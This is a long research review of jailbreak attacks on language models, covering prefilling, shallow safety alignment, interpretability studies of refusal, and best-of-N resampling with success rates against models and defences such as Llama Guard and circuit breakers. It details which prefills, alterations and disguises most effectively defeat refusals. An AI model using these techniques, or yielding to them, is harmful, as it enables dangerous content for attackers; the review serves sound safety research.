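A smaller study, *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026), found a more modest gain from combining prefills. It tested a handful of prefills on all 520 AdvBench requests. On a Llama model, the combination succeeded on 87.7% of requests, compared with 77.1% for the best single prefill. On a Gemma model, the figures were 26.9% and 23.1%. A few similar openings may all fail on the same requests, so trying them all would help only a little. On a Qwen model, one prefill did far better than the others, but it had no such lead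 on Llama or Gemma.

Struppek and colleagues also compared prefills with altering a model's parameters to remove its refusals. With five plain attempts per request, altered versions of GPT-OSS 120B, Qwen3-Next Instruct and Qwen3-Next Thinking complied with 98%, 92% and 78% of the ClearHarm requests. These rates are close to those achieved with 115 prefills on the original models. Prefilling is less work because it doesn't require changing the parameters.

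GPT-5.2 compared answers from each prefilled model with answers from its altered version, judging clarity, completeness and depth. For GPT-OSS, it judged the prefilled model's answer better in 87% of pairs. For Qwen3-Next, it judged the altered version's answer better in 86% of pairs for the Instruct model and 92% for the Thinking model. Prefills can therefore match an altered model's compliance rate and still produce less useful answers.

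### Model size and reasoning

Larger models did not resist prefills better. For every instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, at least one of the 115 prefills worked on 97% or 98% of the requests. The largest model was better at refusing requests without a prefill. Given 115 attempts at each request, it complied at least once with 67% of them, compared with 89% for the smallest.

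Larger thinking versions of Qwen3-2507 were more vulnerable, with a broad success rate of 70% at 4 billion parameters, 78% at 30 billion and 84% at 235 billion. These models differ from the Llama models in architecture and training, so the pattern may not be due to size.

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before their final answer. This could protect them by giving them room to reconsider, and two of the reasoning models did hold up better than the rest. In its standard set-up, GPT-OSS 120B gave harmful help on 25% of the requests with at least one of the 115 prefills. Qwen3-Next Thinking did so on 75%, though the most effective single kind of prefill worked on only 32%.

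Neither result held against prefills written for the particular model. These raised the attack success rate to 92% on GPT-OSS and to between 55% and 84% on Qwen3-Next Thinking, depending on the version of the attack. Struppek and colleagues did little tuning to reach these rates. A test that uses only general-purpose prefills can therefore make a model look much safer than it is against an attacker who has studied it.

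With the full set of prefills, attacks on the other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, succeeded at least 96% of the time. The harmful content usually appeared in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the reasoning typically contained well-organised instructions or working code. That is reasonable for an open-weight model, whose user can read all of its output. The figures would mean less for a hosted service that shows users only the final answer.

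The 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking also depends on the strict judging rule, which requires both judges to approve the same reply. The rate would have been 96% with one judge alone and 100% with the other. The judges often approved different replies to the same request, perhaps because the model gave many answers of borderline usefulness or because one judge was too lenient.

### Newer models behind an interface

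Open-weight models make up all of the evidence from Struppek and colleagues, and none of their six large models is from later than 2025. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, tested three models through their official programming interfaces: Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. For each condition they sent 100 requests from AdvBench, with one reply per request:

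| Model | No prefill | Generic agreeing phrase | Agreement that names the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1% | 78% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 19% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The popular explanation is roughly right for the Gemini model. A generic phrase got the model to comply with most requests on the first attempt. Naming the task made no clear difference, since a gap of five points on 100 requests could easily be chance. Google's interface applies no safety filter to this family of models by default, so the model's own training was the only obstacle.

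The DeepSeek result is closer to the average that Struppek and colleagues found. A generic phrase may do worse partly because replies that start to help often break off. After the generic phrase, 41% of DeepSeek's replies began to give harmful help, but more than half of those stopped before completing it. When the prefill named the task, 58% began to help and nearly all of those finished.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave full harmful help in 1% of cases with either prefill. When Andriushchenko and colleagues used a prefill alone, older Claude models complied with 16% to 64% of requests on the first attempt. The two studies used different selections from AdvBench and different judges, but such a large gap probably reflects a real improvement. This suggests developers can make a model resist simple prefills even when the interface accepts them. Some later Claude models reject prefills altogether.

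Brůna and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash to judge the replies, including its own. One of the researchers rescored 100 replies by hand and agreed with its ratings in 92% of cases, but this check covered only one model and one type of attack. The 1% result for Claude Haiku 4.5 also comes from only two simple agreeing prefills, with one attempt each. Qwen3-Next Thinking also looked robust against most single kinds of prefill, but when Struppek and colleagues tried all 115, it complied with three-quarters of the requests.

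## Why the opening words can override refusal

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, describe a prefill as a direct manipulation of the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Any text at the start of a reply changes those probabilities, so this description doesn't explain why a few words can outweigh a model's training to refuse, or why they often fail to. Researchers have offered two main explanations. One is that training to continue text and follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. The other is that safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens of a reply. Both could be true, and in more recent experiments researchers have examined models' internal workings to see how the opening words take effect.

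### Competing objectives

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that some jailbreaks exploit a conflict between three goals of training: continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. An instructed prefix exploits this conflict in two steps. First, the instruction to begin with certain words looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the words. Second, refusals rarely follow such words in ordinary text, so pretraining makes the model more likely to go on to answer. With a prefill, the attacker writes the words, and only the second step remains.

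To test whether the wording of the opening matters, Wei and colleagues compared an agreeing opening with a neutral one, "Hello!", on 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 complied with seven requests (22%) when told to open with agreement, two (6%) when told to open with "Hello!", and one (3%) with no added instruction. These counts are small, so the evidence is thin. A second comparison showed a larger difference. GPT-4 complied with 25% of the requests when the instructions ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, and with none when they encouraged that wording.

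Claude v1.3 complied with none of the requests when the agreeing opening was used. Either objective can evidently override the other, and the explanation can't be used to predict which one will. Wei and colleagues also couldn't examine the inside of either model, so they could confirm their hypothesis only indirectly.

They argued that larger models wouldn't solve the problem, because the conflict lies in the training objective. RLHF, for example, can include a penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities. The Llama 3 results from Struppek and colleagues fit this argument, since prefills worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits it less well, because it resisted simple prefills. The conflict may be built into this style of training, but developers can apparently train models to favour refusal much more strongly than they did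 in 2023.

### Safety training a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, asked where in a reply safety training makes a difference. The probability of a particular harmful answer to a request x is a product:

P(answer | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest of answer | x, first token).

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it produces the first token times the probability that it completes the answer from there. Training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first probability. In the extreme case, the model never starts a harmful answer but would always finish one that had been started for it. A prefill supplies the first token, so only the second probability matters. Qi and colleagues call safety training that works mainly on the first few tokens "shallow"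 alignment.

To measure the depth, they compared the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the chat versions. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each token of an answer, they calculated how far the chat model's probabilities for the next token differed from the base model's. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

sum over all tokens of P_chat(token) × log(P_chat(token) / P_base(token)),

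which is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ.

Suppose a base model opens with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40%, while the chat version opens with "Sure" 3% of the time and "Sorry" 97%. The divergence at the first token is then about 0.77, using natural logarithms. If both models continue in the same way after "Sure", the divergence at every later token of that reply is zero. In the real measurements, the divergence was also much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards.

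Some of this decline might occur anyway, because a long stretch of existing text narrows down the next word for any model. But it isn't inevitable. Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat extra training that included 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, and the divergence at later tokens rose to a much higher level. They then prefilled both versions with the opening tokens of the harmful answers:

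| Tokens prefilled | Harmful replies, original chat model | Harmful replies, after extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Without a prefill, the original chat model's rate was near zero. Most of the rise came with the first five tokens, and going from 20 to 40 added almost nothing, as one would expect if the protection is at the start of the reply. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to only 68.6% of the same requests without a prefill, so 57% is not far from what one would expect of a model with no deeper protection. These prefills were pieces of real harmful answers, which give a model more to build on than words of agreement do.

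Text that begins with a refusal also usually continues as one. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the Llama 2 base model with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither model had any safety training, so both had learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training therefore had an easy way to produce refusals, by making the opening words of a refusal very likely. The chat models' replies do begin very uniformly, and 96.1% of Llama 2 7B Chat's replies to these requests began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

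The usual training methods do little to move a model beyond this shortcut. People who write example replies don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In RLHF, the model learns from scores on its own replies. If only one in 10,000 of those replies opens harmfully, training will almost never penalise a harmful opening, and how the model continues after one will stay largely as it was after pretraining.

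Shallow alignment would also explain why repeated attempts work. If a refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens, randomly sampling a compliant opening can lead to a complete harmful answer. Qi and colleagues tested an attack that samples replies under varied settings, such as different temperatures. It succeeded on 54.9% of their requests with the original Llama 2 7B Chat and on 11.3% after the extra training. The training made refusals more robust to both prefills and random variation, which suggests that the two attacks exploit the same weakness, at least in this model.

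### The harm signal comes before the prefill

An agreeing opening might work by making the model lose track of the fact that the request is harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested this on small open-weight models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B, with requests from AdvBench. The model refused all 100 requests without a prefill, but only 3% with the prefill "Sure, here is". Kwon detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. Because this method can count an evasion as compliance, Kwon also checked 50 replies for harmful content and found it in 45 of the 48 that weren't refusals.

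For each token, a model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the hidden state at the last token before the reply. It separated the two almost perfectly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the requests that the model complied with under the prefill scored 0.975 on average, while harmless instructions scored 0.055.

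The prefill can't change this score. In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, and the prefill comes after the request. The state that the probe uses is therefore the same whatever text follows. Kwon acknowledges that this is a consequence of the architecture and not an experimental finding. The experiment does show that the score was high in the first place, so a weak harm signal can't explain the compliance.

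When the prefill is weaker, the probe's score still gives some indication of whether the model will refuse. With a noncommittal opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29. A randomly chosen refused request had a higher score than a randomly chosen complied-with request 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer (50% would be chance).

Kwon then tried to bring refusal back. Harmful and harmless requests differ along a particular direction in the space of hidden states, and Kwon added a fixed amount of this "harm direction" to the states of selected tokens in the reply:

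| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Start of the reply only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole stretch | 41% |

The halves are of a stretch of only 22 tokens, four from the prefill and 18 that the model generated. The first half is therefore the prefill and about seven generated tokens, or roughly the first dozen tokens, not half of a full answer. In a follow-up test, Kwon added the signal to the generated tokens but not to the prefill, and refusal stayed at 3% or below, so the signal had to be present at the attacker's own words to have any effect.

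Part of the effect is unrelated to harm. In a separate run, the harm direction raised refusal to 48%, while random directions of the same size raised it to 14% on average. Completely replacing the hidden state at the start of the reply produced 100% refusal, even when the replacement came from harmless requests. A large enough disturbance apparently interrupts the model's compliant reply, and this model then defaults to refusing.

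Another intervention had a stronger and more specific effect. Kwon calculated the average difference between the model's hidden states early in a refusal and early in a compliant reply. Adding this difference to the early part of new replies under attack raised refusal to 74%, compared with 0% for a random change of the same size, so the prefill had not destroyed the model's ability to refuse these requests. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

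### Continuation or suppression

These results leave two possibilities. The prefill might suppress whatever produces refusals, or it might just make a helpful continuation so likely that a refusal rarely starts. To tell them apart, Kwon blocked the first nine generated tokens from drawing on the prefill through attention, the mechanism that lets each new token use information from earlier ones. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

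Blocking attention to the prefill raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24% and cut the share of replies with harmful content from 51% to 18%. In the control, the refusal rate was 1%, and 50% of replies still had harmful content. Blocking attention only later in the reply had almost no effect.

Suppression of a safety mechanism by the prefill would not fully explain this result, because blocking attention to the prefill also reduces harmful content in models without safety training. Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no safety training and so has no learned refusal mechanism to suppress. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, and stayed at 64% in the control. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, it fell from 68% to 30%, with 66% in the control.

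Chat and base models therefore both keep producing the harmful answer partly because they keep drawing on its opening words, as they would with any text. When Kwon stopped the models from drawing on those words, the chat model often refused and the base model drifted into something else. This favours ordinary continuation as the main mechanism, though some suppression could also be at work in the chat model.

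Kwon looked for such an extra effect by blocking the prefill, which made compliant words less likely, and measuring which words gained the lost probability. In the chat model, 24% of it went to words that begin refusals, compared with 3% in the base model. Safety training has added some tendency to refuse, but the measurement can't show whether the prefill had been suppressing that tendency or whether the model just defaults to refusal when nothing else is likely.

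Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, argue that continuation and refusal actively compete. They moved a phrase that invites continuation from inside the user's message to just after it, which made Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5-7B comply much more often. They then searched for the attention heads responsible, which are among the many small units that carry out attention. They called a head a safety head if switching it off increased compliance, and a continuation head if switching it off reduced compliance.

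Making these heads stronger had the opposite effects. On AdvBench, 16% of the attacks on Llama 2 succeeded with the heads unchanged. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five lowered this to 4.4%, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. So the two kinds of head do have opposing effects, but this is not evidence that the prefill suppresses the safety heads, because heads can have opposing effects without weakening each other. Deng and colleagues also tested only chat models, so they had no equivalent of Kwon's base-model control, and they judged replies of at most 32 tokens.

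Kwon found no such heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where switching off any single head left refusals intact. The two findings may be compatible, because Kwon tested plain requests, which the model always refused, while Deng and colleagues tested attacks that only sometimes worked. A single head is more likely to matter when the model could easily either refuse or comply. The two studies also used different models.

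*J-Anchor* measures how strongly the hidden states throughout the prefill point towards refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and words about harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both signals weaken as the prefill goes on. By the end, the refusal signal has fallen to the level found with harmless requests, while the harm signal is still above that level. This doesn't conflict with Kwon's unchanged reading, which comes from a token before the prefill.

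Ordinary continuation would make the refusal signal fade even without suppression, because "sorry" becomes a less likely next word as a helpful answer goes on. On StrongREJECT, restoring the signal cut the success rate of a short prefill on Llama 3.1 8B from 65.2% to 1.0%, while random changes lowered it only to 49.5%. On a Gemma model, however, random changes lowered the rate to 0.3%, so the result there shows little about refusal in particular.

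Kwon's experiments provide the best evidence on the dispute, but the full set of interventions covers only two small models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. The prefill was less effective on larger models, cutting refusal from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium. In the 7B chat model, blocking attention to the prefill reduced harmful content but did not restore refusals. Even in the smallest model, blocking restored refusal in only 24% of cases, so most of the prefill's effect must come through other mechanisms. Nearly all the harmful requests came from AdvBench, and the probe classified harmful requests with different wording much less confidently, with an average score of 0.49.

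### Refusal that resumes part-way through

If safety training affected only the first few tokens, a model that got past them should complete the answer. If the model instead keeps answering because it tends to continue text consistently, refusal should become likely again wherever the text could naturally change direction.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) created such a point artificially. They first confirmed that long prefills still work on models newer than Llama 2. With 25 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to below 10% for several open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

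They then inserted the label that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of the harmful reply, as if a new turn were starting. This brought refusals back: Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even with 500 tokens of harmful text before the label, and most of the other well-trained models also exceeded 95%. The label worked less well on a small DeepSeek model, but a probe could still detect the harm almost perfectly from the model's hidden state at the label.

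The word "shallow" can therefore mislead, because whether these models refuse depends less on how many tokens have passed than on whether the text is at a point where a reply begins. A new turn interrupts the answer and makes a refusal plausible again.

Models can also return to refusing without a label. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, gave six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families harmful questions that ended in an unfinished sentence. The models complied with these more often than with complete questions. When they did refuse, they tended to do so only after finishing the sentence, which included the harmful material. Adding an instruction not to stop delayed the refusal further.

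Kim and colleagues then looked for individual units, called neurons, whose activity rose when a sentence was ending. Doubling the activity of these neurons produced more immediate refusals, but quadrupling it produced unrelated text. The experiment differs from an ordinary prefill, and they counted any trace of harmful content as a success. Still, refusals that come only at the end of a sentence are much easier to explain if models avoid breaking off where people rarely do than if safety training affects only the start of a reply.

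The type of opening mattered too. Phrases that introduced a method or a first step were among the most effective, while hypothetical openings and ones that signalled a correction led to less compliance than the complete question. This may help explain why generic agreement did so much worse than naming the task in the tests by Struppek and colleagues. A writer can easily turn to an objection after a general offer of help, but it is harder to do so halfway into the task. That would also explain why many DeepSeek V4 Flash replies broke off after a generic phrase.

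Kwon's result that the second half of the stretch hardly matters also needs qualifying. In one test, *J-Anchor* gave Qwen3.5-4B prefills of 500 tokens, which succeeded on 91.7% of StrongREJECT requests. Restoring the refusal signal only in the tokens generated after the prefill cut this to 4.8%, compared with 18.2% when the signal was restored only during the prefill. *J-Anchor*'s method corrects several directions at every token, whereas Kwon added a fixed amount of a single direction, so a stronger or better-aimed signal may still work late in a reply.

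### Models that reason first

A model that reasons before it answers may choose between helping and refusing later than its first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the user's intent and then state a decision. Throughout the assessment, its token probabilities differ from those of the version without this training. The difference peaks around the token that states the decision and then fades, much as it does after the first few tokens in Llama 2.

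This suggests a more general form of the shallow-alignment explanation, in which safety training acts mainly up to the point of decision, wherever that is. If so, words of agreement placed before the assessment would have limited effect because the model still has to make the assessment, but safety training would do little to counter words placed after the decision. The measurement shows only where training changed the model's probabilities, and doesn't test either kind of prefill.

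If a model continues text as it ordinarily would, reasoning that begins with agreement should tend to stay agreeable. But people who think aloud often change their minds, so a reversal is less out of place in a chain of reasoning than in a set of instructions. An agreeing phrase should therefore have less effect at the start of the reasoning than at the start of the answer, even in a model not specially trained to assess intent.

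Existing results don't settle whether reasoning gives a model another chance to refuse. GPT-OSS 120B resisted general-purpose prefills, which fits the idea, but prefills written for that model succeeded, which counts against it. Struppek and colleagues didn't trace the mechanism inside the models they tested. Kwon and Deng and colleagues studied models that answer directly, and *J-Anchor* switched off the reasoning mode in its Qwen models. A direct test would place the same words of agreement before the reasoning, during it and after the decision, and measure the harm and refusal signals each time.

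## What counts as another attempt

An attacker who can't prefill a reply has to get the model to write a compliant opening itself, which may take many attempts. After a refusal, the attacker can send the same words again, change them at random, or rewrite the request in response to the refusal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This formula works for repeated and randomly changed requests, but not for rewrites that respond to a refusal.

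### Independent attempts and informed rewrites

Researchers use "resampling" to mean sending the same prompt again. The model computes the same probabilities each time, and the replies differ only because the software picks tokens at random. Each attempt needs a new conversation, because an earlier refusal in the same conversation would change the probabilities.

In best-of-N jailbreaking, a program randomly changes the form of the request before each attempt, for example its capitalization or spelling. These changes, called augmentations, leave the meaning readable. Attempts therefore differ in both the input and the model's random choice of tokens.

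An informed rewrite is based on the model's previous reply. For example, a person might read the refusal and add an innocent-sounding reason for asking. Some attacks use a second language model to read each reply and revise the request over several rounds.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats N attempts as running in parallel, which suggests testing for independence by asking whether the attempts could all be sent at once. An attacker could send a hundred copies of a request, or a hundred random alterations of it, at the same time without making them less effective. A rewrite based on the previous reply has to wait for that reply. Its chance of success changes as the attacker learns or pursues a bad idea, so no single p applies to every attempt.

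Whole searches can still behave like independent attempts. Nguyen and colleagues attacked Vicuna 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, with a search that rephrases a request for up to five rounds. One search per request succeeded on 16% of 50 requests, and with five separate searches per request, at least one succeeded on 64%. If the searches were independent and each had a 16% chance on every request, that second figure would be 58%, which is fairly close to the observed result.

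The same study also tried a fixed fictional template, which never changes in response to a refusal. It succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply each, and at least one of five replies succeeded on 66% of requests. If every request had the same 32% chance per reply, five replies would have succeeded on 85% of requests, so the template probably worked much better on some requests than on others. The 32% and 66% figures are rough because each comes from one run on 50 requests.

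### What makes the replies differ

Resampled replies vary more at higher temperatures. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) measured this effect on requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, 43% of replies differed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens. About half of those did not begin like a known refusal, and the rest refused in different words.

Sending the same words again at temperature zero adds little, because only small rounding differences change the reply. Larsen found that between 5% and 12% of requests, depending on the model, received more than one label across five attempts at temperature zero, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. For one Qwen model, 81 requests had mixed labels at temperature zero, at least 9 of them only because the judge was inconsistent.

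Random alterations add a second source of variation, since some versions of a request work better than others. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates the two by counting N altered versions and M replies to each. If p_a is the chance that a single reply to version a complies, the chance of at least one success is

1 − [average over versions of (1 − p_a)^M]^N.

If each version gets one reply, this becomes the usual 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the average of p_a over all possible versions.

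Suppose one in ten versions of a prompt succeeds 20% of the time and the rest never do, so the average chance is 2% per attempt. Trying ten different versions once each gives an 18% chance of at least one success. Getting ten replies to a single randomly chosen version gives only a 9% chance, because nine times out of ten that version never works. Replies to the same version are independent of each other only once that version is fixed, so someone who counts them as ten fresh alterations will overestimate the chance of success.

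Biroli also found that the chance of success depends partly on the model's internal state before the reply starts. A simple probe that read only the hidden state at the end of the altered request accounted for 69% of the variation in success between versions of the same request. Most of the alterations added noise to the model's internal representation of the input, which an ordinary user can't do, though a further test with changed characters gave a similar pattern. The main judge was also unreliable. When people checked the replies it had flagged as harmful from one model, they agreed with only 14% of its verdicts. The probe may therefore have learned to predict some of the judge's mistakes.

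### Varied decoding settings in 2023

In 2023, Huang and colleagues published an early demonstration of repeated attempts that left the requests unchanged and varied how the software chose tokens. They used 49 decoding settings, which differed in temperature and in how unlikely a token the software could pick. For each harmful request, they generated eight replies per setting, 392 in all, and a scoring model selected the most harmful-looking one for the judge.

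Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate on Llama 2 13B Chat from varying the settings, compared with 31% for the optimised suffixes of Zou and colleagues. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object that the suffix attack got only one reply per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. The two figures therefore don't show that varying the settings is the better attack.

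Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, using the same 100 requests. They generated 49 replies per request under each setting to compare changing the settings with asking again. The average success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature.

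The average stayed level because higher temperatures had opposite effects on different requests. Many requests that had often succeeded now did so less often, while others that had almost never succeeded now had a small chance. For example, if two of ten requests always succeed and the other eight never do, the average is 20% and repetition adds nothing. If the two instead succeed 60% of the time and the eight succeed 10% of the time, the average is still 20%, but nearly all ten will succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

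Repeated plain requests can therefore work about as well as elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature. They counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. The earlier study, also using about 50 attempts, had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. It had tried plain requests only once each and reported 31%.

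The 83% is a poor estimate of danger, since many of the 160 requests were fairly innocent (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps). The two studies also used different judges. But the 83% does support the recommendation of Chouldechova and colleagues that anyone who proposes a new jailbreak, and counts the best of many attempts, should show that it beats asking the plain question the same number of times.

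### Best-of-N jailbreaking in 2024

Hughes and colleagues published the main study of randomly altered requests in December 2024. They used 159 HarmBench requests, leaving out those about copyright. Before each attempt, a program scrambled letters within words, changed capitals at random and occasionally replaced a character. It then sent the altered request at temperature 1, and GPT-4o judged the reply. The process stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts.

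Human reviewers checked every reply that the judge had flagged and reclassified the false positives as failures. Because a flagged reply ended the run, a false positive could prevent a real success later. Hughes and colleagues think this is why the results for some models levelled off. But their standard for success was generous, because they counted relevant harmful information even when it was incomplete.

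| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

When Hughes and colleagues sent each request once without changes, the success rate was 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and zero for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They switched off the Gemini models' optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. Similar methods worked with pictures of text and recorded speech. With up to 7,200 attempts, image attacks succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o, and speech attacks on 71% of requests to its voice version.

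Best-of-N jailbreaking also partly overcame a defence called circuit breakers, which trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it begins to produce harmful content. A version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers complied at least once with 52% of the requests, compared with 94% for a Llama model of the same size without them. Cygnet, a hosted model from the security company Gray Swan that combined circuit breakers with undisclosed defences, complied with 67% of the requests. That result required a specially written system prompt, which an ordinary chatbot user usually can't supply.

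### How much the alterations contributed

Hughes and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 500 times to separate the effect of altering requests from the effect of repeating them. With 500 attempts each, altered requests succeeded on 24% of the set with Gemini 1.5 Pro. That was 3.5 times the rate for unaltered requests, which must have been about 7%.

With alterations, the rates were 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were 22 and 3.5 times the rates without them. The rates without alterations were therefore about 2.5% for one model and 19% for the other. The paper's text and detailed results are inconsistent about which model had which rate, though the detailed results suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lower one. Either way, most of the success at 500 attempts depended on changing the request.

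Temperature mattered less once the requests varied. At temperature zero, sending the unaltered text 500 times barely raised the success rate. With alterations and up to 10,000 attempts, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero reduced success by only 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus, because each new version of a request could still produce a new reply. The reduction was much larger for Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 27.7%.

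Hughes and colleagues then sent each successful altered request another 100 times. At temperature 1, these requests succeeded again 46.0% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24.3% on GPT-4o and 14.9% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. At temperature 0, the averages were slightly higher, but most altered requests worked either nearly every time or hardly ever.

The successes were partly luck, but a repeat success rate of 46% is very high compared with a typical attempt's success rate. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it took 250 attempts per request before half of the requests had succeeded, so for about half of them the average chance per attempt was below roughly 0.3%. If the wording made no difference, a successful version of such a request would work again about as rarely as any other version. The search must therefore have found versions that were much better than average, even though many of them still failed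 more often than they worked.

Hughes and colleagues found no clear relationship between the alterations that succeeded and the content of the request, and the models couldn't distinguish successful versions from failed ones. However, a request that took many attempts on one model usually took many on another, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Correlations between the model with circuit breakers and the others were lower, at 0.3 to 0.5.

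### Text before the request

Hughes and colleagues reduced the number of attempts needed by placing extra text before the request. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this text was a hundred examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, a method called many-shot jailbreaking. The examples raised the success rate of a single attempt from 0.6% to 6.3%. Combined with random alterations, they cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

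Most of this reduction comes from a higher chance of success per attempt. When that chance, p, is small, the average number of attempts needed is 1/p, so raising p tenfold cuts the attempts by about nine-tenths. The combination also raised the final success rate by 20 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 27 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 86% to 97% for GPT-4o.

For the GPT and Gemini models, a second language model wrote the extra text, revising each draft based on how well the previous one had done on a small batch of requests. This informed rewriting ends before the later attempts begin. Those attempts change the chosen text only at random, so they are independent and the formula applies.

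One of the texts that Hughes and colleagues print places the request in a fictional setting and includes an instruction to begin every reply with words of agreement. The experiment therefore combines an instructed prefix with thousands of attempts. They didn't test the instruction on its own, so its contribution is unknown.

### When a hundred replies are one attempt

A hundred replies don't always count as a hundred attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this problem in their own tests of an attack that disguises a request as a programming task. Each set of a hundred replies was in effect one attempt repeated, because the disguise is always the same for a given request and they had set the model's temperature to zero. The results looked normal because every reply was genuine and small differences in processing meant that the replies weren't all identical.

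The researchers raised the temperature to 1 and repeated all of the experiments. They also recommend that anyone running such tests divide the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. In the corrected experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio doesn't always indicate a mistake, because a filter that blocks a request may return the same stock refusal every time.

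The corrected experiments compared several ways of using a hundred attempts. The next table shows how many of 100 HarmBench requests Llama 3.1 8B complied with at least once. SAGE is a published defence that has the model assess a request before answering it. Llama Guard 3 is a separate classifier that screens each request and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

| Form of the request | Same text each time? | No defence | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
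|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random character changes | No | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Paraphrases | No | 69 | Not tested | 52 |
| Programming task | Yes | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Programming task, paraphrased | No | 99 | 74 | 57 |

With no defence, random changes to characters beat resampling by 89 to 52, which agrees with Hughes and colleagues. The programming disguise did slightly better than the character changes and relied much less on repetition, usually working within two attempts. In a separate round of tests, about half of individual replies to the disguised requests complied, compared with 11% for the character changes.

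Llama Guard 3 gives the same verdict each time it classifies the same text, so sending one text a hundred times counts as a single attempt to get past it. The attacker gets a hundred replies from the model only if that text passes. Against this classifier, varying the text of the disguised request raised the number of successes from 13 to 57. Against SAGE, varying the text made no clear difference (67 and 74 successes), but disguising the request raised successes from 7 to 67.

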